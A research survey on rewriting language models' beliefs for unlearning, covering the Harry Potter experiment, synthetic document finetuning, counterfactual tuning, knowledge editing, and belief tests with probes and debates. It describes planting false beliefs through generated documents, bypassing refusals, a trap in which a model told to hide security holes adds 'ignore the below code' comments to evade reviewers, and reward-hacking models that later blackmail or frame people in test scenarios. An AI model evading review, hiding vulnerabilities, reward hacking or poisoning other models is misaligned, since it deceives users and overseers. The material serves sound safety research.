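Wang and colleagues propose PerMU, which targets the words related to an answer as well as the answer itself. It adds random noise to the most sensitive tokens of a question, typically the name of its subject, so that the model can no longer retrieve the fact and predicts from grammar and context instead. PerMU subtracts the original prediction from this disturbed one to produce a target in which every word connected with the true answer has a low probability, then trains the model towards that target. Wang and colleagues report improvements of up to 50.40 percent in forgetting the target data and 40.73 percent in forgetting the related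 versions.

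## How belief-level methods write a false account over a true one

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU make the true answer less likely or harder to compute, but they don't determine what the model will produce instead. Belief-level methods start with a false replacement answer and rely on it to displace the true one.

### Generic replacements for Harry Potter

The idea came from an attempt at ordinary unlearning. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat behave as if it had never trained on the Harry Potter books. They saw two problems with gradient ascent. When Harry introduces himself, penalizing "Harry" after "My name is" would damage the model's grasp of that phrase, which has nothing to do with the books. When the text names Harry's two best friends, making "Ron" less likely would just make "Hermione" the most likely word, much as in the squeezing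 effect.

"Who's Harry Potter?" finetuned a model to predict, for every token in the Harry Potter books, what a model that had not been trained on them would have predicted. No such model existed, so the paper combined two methods to estimate its predictions.

For the first, they trained a copy of the model further on the books, until it completed even a neutral phrase like "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. Tokens whose scores rise in this reinforced copy probably belong to the books. With v for the list of logits, the estimate is

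v_generic = v_base − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_base),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and α was 5. Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a logit of 10 and "his" a logit of 8, while the reinforced copy gives them 11 and 7.5. "Ron" drops to 10 − 5 · 1 = 5, "his" stays at 8, and "his" becomes the new training target. The formula fails when the copy merely reorders the friends. If "Hermione" gains a little and "Ron" loses a little, only "Hermione" gets a penalty and "Ron" remains the target.

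For the second estimate, GPT-4 went through passages of the books and listed about 1,500 distinctive names and expressions, each with a neutral substitute, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch, "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, and "Jon" for Harry. Eldan and Russinovich put the substitutes into the text, recorded the original model's predictions at each position, and used those predictions as targets for the unaltered text. The text still contains the name Harry Potter, but the model learns to continue it as it would for an unknown boy called Jon. This would also train the model on sentences in which Harry introduces himself as Jon, so they left repeated names out of the loss. In the combined method, the logits for the altered text replace v_base in the formula.

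Unlearning took about 150 training steps, or roughly one hour on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 184,000 processor-hours for pretraining. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero. On 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the books, a familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell only from 0.577 to 0.557.

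The new answers were false, but nobody had planned them. The model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and gave him a talking cat and a dragon as best friends. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) lists other answers from the same model that contradict each other. In one, *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* is a mystery novel by Chris Moriarty, and in another, no book series called "Harry Potter" exists.

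The model could also still produce the true account. Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks, such as the wizards' insult "Mudblood", and released the model so that others could look for more. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model, when asked in Russian, replied that Harry Potter is a fictional character and named J. K. Rowling's novels. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), another reply, describes the task as "harder than reported" in its subtitle. Eldan and Russinovich had also warned that the books' many unusual names may have made the task easier, and that nonfiction offers fewer distinctive terms to replace.

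### From one false claim to 40,000 documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) puts a single planned falsehood in place of these accidental ones. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, adapted the pipeline from two earlier studies of AI misbehaviour. One of their examples is a set of bad baking tips, including an oven temperature of 450°F for cakes instead of the usual 350°F. For that claim, the pipeline runs as follows:

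1. The developer prepares a universe context, a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. It presents 450°F as the professional standard and gives supporting reasons.
2. A language model condenses this into key facts, such as the temperature itself.
3. For each key fact, the language model thinks up types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks, news articles or academic papers.
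4. It turns each type into more specific ideas. A textbook might become a chapter on oven settings for apprentice bakers.
5. It writes several full documents for each idea.
6. It criticizes and rewrites each document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the universe context. This removes leftover placeholders such as "[Name here]" and stray statements of the true temperature.

The developer then finetunes the target model on the documents as if they were more pretraining text, usually making one pass through about 40,000 of them. Slocum and colleagues, who built on this pipeline, report an average of about 500 tokens per document, or about 20 million tokens per claim. Generating that much text with Claude 3.5 Haiku cost about $80.

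The universe context has to cover more than the false claim because the claim raises further questions. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, a reader might ask whether a year on Earth would have a different length. Slocum and colleagues note that a detailed context can answer such questions in advance. Otherwise, different documents might answer them differently, and the model would learn a muddle like the one about Harry Potter.

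The training uses the ordinary prediction loss, with no term aimed at the old answer. For example, a model might give 350 a probability of 0.9 and 450 a probability of 0.02 after "Preheat the oven to", with each temperature treated as one token. A step of size η on a document containing 450 then raises the logit of 450 by 0.98η and lowers that of 350 by 0.9η. Once 450 has reached a probability of 0.99, the same step raises its logit by only 0.01η. Training therefore settles, whereas gradient ascent would keep changing the model. But training also almost stops suppressing the old answer once the new one dominates, and any effect on contexts that the documents don't cover has to come from generalization.

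The contents of the documents therefore matter a good deal. Wang and colleagues originally reported that revising the documents drastically strengthened the implanted belief, and for some claims decided whether the implant worked at all. In June 2025 they added a note explaining that, because of a bug, the language model that wrote the first drafts had not received the universe context. The drafts were poor and sometimes inconsistent as a result, and revision repaired them. With the bug fixed, revision helps more modestly, and their other results did not change. Slocum and colleagues later found that one round of revision helps, while a second makes no difference or does slight harm.

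Stating the false claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with the universe context mattered much more than making them realistic. Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the model's answers barely changed. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, though it also made the documents more generic. Adding more documents helped up to a point. The model usually adopted the false claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims required more.

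Repetition is apparently enough for a model to state a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, but it takes varied documents for the model to use the claim elsewhere. Wang and colleagues trained one model on a million tokens of documents and another on a million tokens of paraphrased universe context. The two models did about equally well when shown the true and the false account and asked which was more likely. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of texts at 40,000 and varied how many distinct prompts had produced them. Variety hardly affected direct questions, which agrees with the earlier result, but it made a large difference when the claim was only indirectly relevant, as when the model had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

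Models also learn about as well from the synthetic texts as from real ones. Wang and colleagues found this when they compared real articles about news events that postdated the model's pretraining with synthetic documents matched by number of tokens. Developers have since used such documents for purposes other than teaching falsehoods. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the specification of how they should behave.

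### A tag and ordinary web text

A model trained only on cake documents learns the temperature they state, but also learns that text tends to be about cakes, and starts to mention them where they don't belong. Slocum and colleagues saw this with a false claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, which in their universe context had excellent trial results and unanimous approval. When they asked the model how American regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases, it gave Relyvrio as an example and cited a supposed 37 percent reduction in patients' decline. Some models could name the subject of the implant when told that they had recently been trained on false information. They named it about as often when told that the information was true, so their answers reflected the topic of the training and not its falsity.

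This would be a serious defect for unlearning. A model that produces its false account of a hazardous subject unprompted draws attention to the subject and might reveal that someone has tampered with the model.

Slocum and colleagues recommend two remedies. They mix the 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, which do the work of a retain set. They also put the same short tag in front of every synthetic document and mask it, meaning that the model reads the tag but training doesn't reward it for predicting the tag. For a document with tokens d₁ to d_n, the loss is

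L = −Σ_i log π_θ(d_i | tag, d₁, …, d_{i−1}),

and the web pages get the same loss without a tag. The habit of starting to write about cakes thus attaches to the tag, which never appears in normal use. The temperature carries over anyway, because a user who asks about baking has already raised the topic.

Each part was necessary. Without the web pages, the model mentioned the implanted subject more often. When Slocum and colleagues kept the tag but also trained the model to predict it, the false belief weakened, especially on indirect questions. With both remedies, the model could hardly ever identify what had been implanted, though it still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model.

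One remaining weakness was that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often brought out the implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues trace this to the synthetic documents, which contain words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text. They advise other researchers to check for such wording, which a developer could avoid.

### False answers to hazardous questions

Wang and colleagues tested SDF as an unlearning method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each of four hazardous topics, they trained the model on documents containing false information. The topics were a poison, an illegal drug, an improvised weapon and a break-in at a high-security laboratory. When asked directly, the finetuned models still refused to help. The researchers then used a known technique to bypass refusals in both the original and finetuned models. The finetuned models almost always gave the false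 information. In the one example the researchers published in full, the instructions call for harmless groceries.

A second, automated attack worked on the finetuned models, and they gave the false version every time. The attack failed on the original Haiku, so there is no baseline for comparison.

On this basis, Wang and colleagues claim only that an attacker who gets past the refusals will obtain misleading rather than accurate information. This could protect better than a refusal, which shows the attacker that there is something to keep trying for, or an RMU model's gibberish, which shows that something is broken. An attacker who gets a fluent, confident-sounding false recipe might stop searching. But that only works if the attacker doesn't notice that the recipe is false. The experiment involved no human attackers and no weight-level methods for comparison.

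They do not claim that the true information is gone, and they cite Deeb and Roger's finding that many unlearning methods leave it in the weights. They suggest a stricter test, which they did not run, of finetuning the model to tell true claims from implanted ones and checking whether it still fails. Almost all of their evidence comes from the model's answers to questions.

The researchers list several open problems. Malicious users might cross-check the model's answers against each other or draw out the knowledge in some other way. A model with access to tools might still help them, for example by finding the correct information online. False beliefs about a dangerous subject could make the model unreliable on harmless neighbouring ones, although a preliminary check found no sign of this. In long deployments, a model that keeps meeting contradictory evidence might gradually correct itself.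 More capable models might recover the truth by careful reasoning or because they know about the technique. When the false claim was highly implausible, models in these experiments already often picked out the truth when they saw both accounts side by side.

Most of these problems arise because a false recipe can be contradicted by anything else the model and the attacker know or can look up, whereas a missing one can't. For example, if a model falsely tells a user to bake at 450°F, the user may find the correct temperature in a cookbook.

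### Wrong answers without the documents

Counterfactual tuning takes much less work. The developer pairs each question in the forget set with a plausible wrong answer and finetunes the model on the pairs. For the cake, this could mean a single question about the oven temperature with the answer "450°F". Deeb and Roger's training on wrong multiple-choice options was similar, but it taught several incompatible answers to each question.

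With so little text, the new answers may not take hold. In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) finetuned a model on counterfactual answers as the first stage of a longer method. After that stage, the model had kept its general abilities but forgotten almost nothing. SDF also uses plain finetuning, so the kind of training can't be the whole explanation. The question-and-answer format probably isn't either. Slocum and colleagues generated varied conversations about their false claims, such as one in which a user planning a course for apprentice chefs is told that 450°F is the definitive temperature. Training on both sides of these conversations worked as well as training on documents, though training only on the assistant's replies, the usual practice, worked less well. A more likely explanation is that SDF repeats the claim thousands of times in different settings.

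CiPO makes up for the missing volume by training directly against the old answer. It applies to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can also leak the old answer. For example, a model could conclude that a cake needs 450°F after noting in its reasoning that most recipes call for 350°F. CiPO therefore replaces the reasoning as well as the answer.

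First, the model itself invents a wrong answer to each question, then works backwards to a chain of reasoning that leads to it without using the forgotten fact. Because the text comes from the model being changed, it already matches that model's style. A warm-up follows, in which the model simply trains on these examples. After that, training proceeds in rounds. In each round the current model answers the forget questions again, its fresh answers become the rejected responses, and the counterfactual ones are the preferred responses. The loss in round t is

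L_t = [t > T] · L_preference + α · L_counterfactual + ω · L_retain,

where the bracket is 0 during the T warm-up rounds and 1 afterwards. The preference term widens the gap between the probabilities of the two responses, and the other two are ordinary prediction losses. Fresh answers matter because a model that has stopped giving one version of the truth may begin to give another, which the next round can then reject. With a fixed set of rejected answers, the method forgot much less.

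Li and colleagues used CiPO to make a model forget 10 percent of the data in R-TOFU, a version of the TOFU benchmark with reasoning added. The forgetting score, where 1 is best, rose from 0.14 to 0.55 for answers and from 0.05 to 0.45 for reasoning. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.62 to 0.59, whereas NPO and methods that train the model to answer "I don't know" reduced it to zero. A version of RMU adapted to reasoning scored higher than CiPO on forgetting in reasoning, at 0.57, but preserved less of what the model was meant to keep.

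They also tested it on 260 questions about private details of real public figures, half of which the model had to forget. Accuracy on that half fell from 80 to 32 percent, and a score for leaks in the reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.44. Accuracy on the other half stayed at about 80 percent. A method that trained only the final answer to be "I don't know" cut accuracy on the forgotten half to 5 percent, but its leak score was still 0.64, and the model answered only 10 percent of the retained questions correctly. Because the model trained with Li and colleagues' method still answers almost a third of the forgotten questions correctly under ordinary questioning, the method does not remove the knowledge completely, although they say it does. They acknowledge elsewhere that leaks may persist when someone deliberately looks for them.

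### Editing one fact at a time

Knowledge editors skip most of the training. ROME, the classic method, treats one part of a layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the model's internal representation of a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes, and the weight matrix W turns it into a value from which later layers produce the answer. To change the answer to 450°F, the editor works out a value v* that leads to the new answer and looks for a small change ΔW such that

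(W + ΔW)·k = v*.

MEMIT makes many such edits at once. AlphaEdit adds the condition ΔW·K₀ = 0, where the columns of K₀ are keys for knowledge that should survive, so the edit doesn't change the layer's output for those keys. GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and store their edits separately, GRACE in a codebook of keys and values and WISE in a side memory of additional weights.

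This kind of edit suits a single sentence better than a whole false account. Slocum and colleagues split their universe contexts into one-sentence claims and gave them to AlphaEdit, which takes its key from the activations at the last word of the subject. Those activations also reflect all the words before it, so if the sentence has a long introduction, the edit attaches to the introduction as well as to the subject. If the sentence is too short, the model can't connect one claim with the next. AlphaEdit often installed one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent belief, and more rewordings of each claim brought no consistent improvement.

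In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li and colleagues used editing methods for an easier task, replacing the correct answer with a refusal, so the model had no false account to keep consistent. They compared these methods with standard unlearning methods on Llama-2-7B, once with 40 real-world facts from pretraining and once with 20 facts from invented contracts, which they had taught the model by finetuning. The table shows how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, which should be low for facts to be forgotten and high for facts to be retained. DPO here means preference training towards "I don't know".

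| Method | World facts, forgotten | World facts, forgotten, reworded question | World facts, retained | Contracts, forgotten | Contracts, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
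| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

AlphaEdit did best on world facts, and rewording the questions made little difference. On the contracts, it destroyed most of the knowledge it should have kept, and the ordinary unlearning methods did better. Li and colleagues suggest that models store pretrained and finetuned knowledge differently and that editors are better suited to pretrained knowledge. ROME and MEMIT wrecked the model in both cases because their changes to the weights accumulate with every edit. But all the forgotten questions can share one refusal, so the researchers merged 80 questions into 16 edits, and both methods then came close to AlphaEdit.

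A low score doesn't guarantee a sensible reply. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model edited with AlphaEdit answered "204 years ago". Li and colleagues got more sensible replies by having the model write a refusal tailored to each question before the edit. After the edit, the model apologized that it could not provide information on *Pride and Prejudice*.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, write editing and unlearning as the same optimization problem:

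minimize L_task(Q₊) + λ₁ · L_pres(Q₋) + λ₂ · R(θ′, θ).

Q₊ contains the questions whose answers should change and Q₋ those whose answers should not, while R penalizes large changes from the old weights θ to the new weights θ′. The two tasks differ only in the target answer in L_task, which is a new fact for editing and a response that favours no answer for unlearning. In the experiments, however, the unlearning method also taught the model the new fact, so the comparison is between two ways of writing one account over another.

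One study compared AlphaEdit with an unlearning method called ReLearn on 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights, using 1 to 10,000 training examples. The facts came from biology, economics, history and physics, and were organized in hierarchies from broad to specific. In the DNA hierarchy, the broadest question is what the double helix is, and one of the most specific is when scientists discovered it. An edit might change that date from 1953 to 1955.

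Editing was more effective with few examples. As the number of examples grew, it enforced the new fact more firmly but introduced contradictions with the rest of the model's knowledge, which Luo and colleagues call consistency collapse. Unlearning changed the target fact less, but it kept the model's knowledge more consistent and did better on unrelated and adversarial questions. Editing tends to change facts it should leave alone, especially when the target fact is high in the hierarchy, while unlearning mostly fails to change related facts. In the cake example, editing might also raise the temperature for bread, while unlearning might leave 350°F in the recipe for cupcakes.

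Luo and colleagues also judge finetuning with LoRA too unstable for continual updates. SDF experiments on open models have mostly used LoRA and succeeded, but they usually implanted a single false claim per model. A developer who wants to overwrite a field of hazardous knowledge would have to implant many false claims and keep them consistent with one another.

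## How deeply an implanted falsehood is held

A developer can easily get a model to say that cakes bake at 450°F by training it on 40,000 documents that make this claim. Unlearning also requires the false temperature to displace the true one, even when a user asks indirectly, argues with the model or shows it a real cookbook. Researchers have built tests for each of these situations, and implanted claims pass some far more easily than others.

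### Four measures of belief

Wang and colleagues write two universe contexts for each claim, one for the false account and one for the true account. They use the pair to generate four kinds of question.

| Measure | What the model sees | What counts as belief |
|---|---|---|
| MCQ Knowledge | A multiple-choice question with four options, which may not include the truth | Choosing the option from the false account |
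| MCQ Distinguish | A multiple-choice question with the true and the false answer among the options | Choosing the false answer |
| Open-Ended Belief | An open question about the subject | An answer that another language model judges closer to the false account |
| Generative Distinguish | Both universe contexts, with a request to reason about which is more likely | Deciding for the false account |

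MCQ Knowledge is the weakest of the four tests. Even models that were not trained on the falsehood beat the 25 percent expected from guessing, because the wording sometimes gives away the answer. Generative Distinguish is the strictest, because the model is told that one account may be false and has room to reason. Wang and colleagues expect both conditions to hold in real use, where a model working through a long task may come across the true fact and think about it.

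The researchers implanted twelve false claims. Four concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, such as the claim that the singer Liam Payne did not die in October 2024. Four concerned earlier events, such as the claim that a judge upheld Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, when she had struck it down. The last four were egregious falsehoods, such as the claim that the result of a calculation depends on where on Earth someone does it. Training raised belief in all three groups of claims, but scores on Generative Distinguish fell steadily as the claims became less plausible.

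The measures differed most clearly on a false law of gravity. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the force, but under the implanted inverse-cube law it would leave an eighth. After training, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the inverse-cube law to solve a physics problem, but correctly rejected it when it had to reason about both accounts side by side. By the behavioural definition of belief, the model held the claim in one context and not in another, which a single score cannot express.

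Wang and colleagues found a similar split when they set a trap for a misbehaving model. They implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". They then told the model in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, to hide security holes in users' programs. The model scored close to zero on Generative Distinguish, yet it sometimes added such comments to its code. A trap can work if the model acts on the claim, even if it rejects the claim on reflection. Unlearning can't rely on this, because an attacker can ask the model to reflect.

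### Twenty-four claims and three ways to implant them

Slocum and colleagues ran a larger comparison in October 2025, with 24 false claims in four classes of plausibility. Claims about events after the model's training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its BRICS application in January 2025, contradict nothing in the training data. Claims about events before the cutoff, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022, contradict some training text but no basic knowledge. Subtle claims are technical falsehoods that sound reasonable, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. Egregious claims, such as inverse-cube gravity, conflict with elementary science or history.

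The researchers implanted each claim in Llama 3.3 70B using prompting, AlphaEdit and synthetic document finetuning (SDF). For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as persuasive as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one.

Tests of generality check whether a model uses the claim when the prompt doesn't mention it. Slocum and colleagues set practical tasks, asked about consequences of the claim, and requested rough numerical estimates that depend on it only after several steps. One implanted claim was "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring", an invented tendency of traders to place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a master's programme in finance should require psychology or more quantitative methods, the SDF model recommended psychology and cited the invented research in support, while the model edited with AlphaEdit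 compared the two options without mentioning the theory. In another case, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

SDF and prompting both did well on these tests, although practical tasks exposed weaknesses on egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed. SDF models also gave the false account in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, even though all the training documents were in English. But prompting, which only puts the claim in the model's instructions, does about as well, so success on these tests doesn't show that training has changed what the model will keep asserting when challenged.

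### Pressure, debate and longer reasoning

Prompting and SDF produced different results when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models on the false claims. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. One of the false claims was that the amendment passed by 52 to 48 percent. The researchers told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model answered that it had failed.

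They also showed the models a passage containing the false result, explained that another model with some false beliefs had written it, and asked what was wrong. The prompted model found the error, but the SDF model made a confused remark about when an abortion ban took effect, then repeated that the amendment had passed. In a four-turn debate, Claude 4 Sonnet argued that the story was incoherent. The SDF model defended it with details from the universe context, such as high turnout in rural counties, whereas the prompted model eventually conceded that its account had problems.

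Most classes of claims implanted by SDF withstood this treatment, but egregious ones were fragile. A model trained on an inverse-cube law of gravity used it in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Showing the model contrary evidence was much more effective than arguing with it. In one test, the model acted as an agent with a web search tool, and its belief in the implanted claim dropped substantially when the search returned the true universe context. The original model moved about as far the other way when its search returned the false account, so the drop is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems. Models tend to follow authoritative text they are shown, whatever they believed before. Even so, the result suggests that a false belief is harder to maintain in a model that can search the web.

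Slocum and colleagues then tested whether a model could correct implanted falsehoods by reasoning. They implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and encouraged longer thought in four ways, including asking for up to 30 steps of thinking and asking it to think for anywhere from five seconds to a full working day. They stopped at about 1,200 tokens because beyond that the model only repeated itself. No method consistently reduced belief. In one case the model mentioned that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still gave 450°F as its answer.

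The model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that current training may not reward models for questioning firmly held facts, and that future training might. In models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, belief in the falsehoods stayed level or rose with size, and implanting worked best in GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested.

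### What probes find in the activations

A model might act on a claim while internally representing it as false. Probes are meant to detect this. A linear probe takes the model's activations a for a statement and computes

p = σ(w·a + b),

where w is a list of weights learned from examples, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A value of p above one half means that the probe classifies the statement as true.

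Slocum and colleagues trained a standard probe on the edited Llama 3.3 70B with 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, none of them about the implanted subjects. They then applied it to pairs of statements, such as one giving 350°F for cakes and one giving 450°F, and counted how often it classified the true statement as false and the false one as true. The rate was high for SDF claims in every class but the egregious one. It was also high for prompted models, even though these had abandoned the same claims under pressure. The standard probe therefore seems to detect what a model is currently treating as true, which may come only from its instructions.

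An adversarial probe is less likely to mistake an implanted falsehood for a truth, because its training examples include implanted claims with their correct labels. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that made the experiment cheaper, and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. For each of these 60 subjects, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. Without the true implants, the probe could learn to recognize text from synthetic documents and label all of it false.

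This probe identified most of the falsehoods implanted with SDF, but it detected none of the claims about events after the cutoff and missed three of the five about earlier events. When the researchers left the true implants out of its training, it did better on earlier events but still missed all the later ones. For the most plausible claims, then, the researchers found no single direction in the activations that separates the falsehood from real knowledge. A linear probe could miss a more complicated difference, so one may still exist.

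The adversarial probe can succeed even if the model believes the claim. A person may remember which facts came from one oddly written textbook without doubting any of them. When Slocum and colleagues broke one adversarial probe down into simpler features, some of the features tracked how normal or conventional a text seemed. The probe may therefore have picked up the documents' style, such as their frequent expressions of surprise. But it also used features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which are harder to explain by style. If a model stores a claim much as it stores a supposition, it may treat the claim differently from a fact in situations the tests haven't covered.

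The distinction between a trace and a doubt also matters less for security than for belief, because a capable model that knew about SDF could use any trace to work out which of its beliefs are suspect. The finetuning test that Wang and colleagues suggested would check for this.

### A model told to pretend

An independent replication showed that the four original measures cannot rule out that a model is only pretending to believe a falsehood. The experimenter trained Llama 3.3 70B to believe that honey spoils, then told the untrained model in the system prompt to pretend that this was true. The pretending model scored 100 percent on all four measures, including Generative Distinguish. It still scored at or near 100 percent when the prompt also included the true account or a warning that the model had just learned something false.

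This shows that a model can get a perfect score while role-playing. It doesn't show that SDF models are pretending, since nobody instructs them to. Many of the later tests have the same limitation. Ordinary prompting does well on practical tasks, numerical estimates and the standard probe, so these three tests can't distinguish belief from role-play.

Slocum and colleagues built their own pretending model and found two conditions under which it differed from an SDF model. It did well on open questions and on choices between the true and false answer, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the replication, where a similar warning made almost no difference. The experiments used different prompts and claims, and a test is a weak safeguard if its result depends that much on wording.

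A more convincing test puts the models in situations where acting on the false claim would cause real harm. A model that is only pretending to believe the claim has a reason to drop it there that a model that believes it lacks. The pretending model gave the false answer far less often than the SDF model on subtle claims and on claims about events before the cutoff. The test assumes that models give up a role when playing it would hurt someone, which isn't always true. In one informal trial, the reasoning model R1 complied with a harmful request even though its reasoning described the setting as fictional.

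Two training experiments by Slocum and colleagues also suggest that SDF does more than teach a role. In one, they put a disclaimer at the top of every synthetic document, stating that someone had inserted the document to make language models believe something false. This weakened belief in egregious claims but barely affected belief in more plausible ones. In the other, they trained the model on conversations whose system prompt told it to pretend that the false account was true. When they removed that prompt for testing, the model no longer expressed the belief at all. They suspect that the instruction directed the changes into a role-playing part of the model and left its ordinary answers unchanged. If plain SDF also taught only pretence, its effects should have been just as easy to remove.

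These results answer the objection fairly well for moderately plausible claims, but much less well for egregious ones, which SDF models often give up under scrutiny anyway.

### Neighbouring beliefs

A fact that a model has really absorbed should also change how it treats related statements. For instance, if astronomers discovered a dwarf planet in 2024, schools are somewhat more likely to have updated their science curricula in 2025. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports a test of this on Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. The test used three of the egregious claims from Wang and colleagues' list, about cakes, a new dwarf planet and location-dependent mathematics.

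For each claim, the experiment used 20 statements that the claim makes more likely, along with their negations. A simple probe measured how strongly the model represented each statement as true. The probe's weights are the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, w = μ_true − μ_false. The table shows how much the probe's readings changed after training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

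| Model and claim | Claim itself, before | Claim itself, change | Consequences, change | Negated consequences, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, cakes | 0.27 | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| 3B, dwarf planet | 0.94 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 3B, mathematics | 0.68 | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| 8B, cakes | 0.09 | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| 8B, dwarf planet | 0.85 | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| 8B, mathematics | 0.40 | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

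The reading for the implanted claim rose every time, but the readings for its consequences did not always rise with it. In the 8B model, the reading for the false baking advice rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while those for the statements that depend on it barely changed. In the 3B model, the change spread more widely, but it also reached unrelated statements. Some of the listed consequences follow only loosely from the claim, so a small shift may be the right response. Still, if a model held the claim as a coherent belief, the readings for its consequences would not fall as the reading for the claim rose.

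Training on falsehoods also weakened the general distinction between true and false. In the 8B model, the gap between the probe's average readings for a separate set of obvious truths and falsehoods shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training the same model on neutral dialogues about booking flights left the gap unchanged, but training it on mathematics problems narrowed the gap to 0.75, so a change of subject can have a similar effect without any false content.

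In the probing experiment, internal readings for related statements moved more when they started near 0 or 1 than when they started in the middle. A general drift towards the middle would produce this pattern, so it does not necessarily mean that strongly held beliefs are the easiest to change. It also does not necessarily contradict Slocum and colleagues' results on plausibility, because the probing experiment measured something different and did not test whether a model would defend an implausible claim under questioning.

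*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that effects on behaviour spread less widely too. Synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of models' answers to directly related questions, but not their answers to more distant questions or their behaviour in practical tasks. Training on conversations in which people voiced liberal or conservative opinions did affect a practical task. Slocum and colleagues had found that SDF claims carry over to such tasks, but those claims were specific facts with obvious uses, such as an oven temperature, rather than broad criticisms of an industry.

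### A belief that later training ignores

All these tests examine a model as it stands. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief also affects what a model learns next.

Jose and Stastny studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the task. Earlier research had found that models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. A system prompt during training that describes the cheating as acceptable can prevent this spread, presumably because cheating then no longer implies that the model is the kind that does forbidden things. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect by implanting a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents (roughly 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. This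 was about ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used per claim.

The implant worked by the usual standards. The model described reward hacking favourably when asked directly, applied this view in related tasks, and maintained it through self-criticism and debate. It also rated its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning to train the model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. Afterwards they gave it scenarios where it could misbehave, such as by blackmailing someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system or framing a colleague for a violation. If the model really believed that cheating is harmless, learning to cheat should not have made it behave worse in other situations.

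The model trained on the documents became more misaligned than models that had never seen them, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. With a system prompt that described the cheating as acceptable, models learned to cheat but stayed about as well behaved as models that had never learned to. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between reward hacking and misconduct, even though they changed its answers about the subject.

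SDF could still shape later learning when no existing association conflicted with the new one. In another experiment, about 19,000 documents described models that reward hack as favouring consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. The original model did not link the two. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons for its moral judgements much more often. Li, Wichers and colleagues had also used synthetic documents to link previously unconnected traits, such as a taste for certain cheeses and pro-American values.

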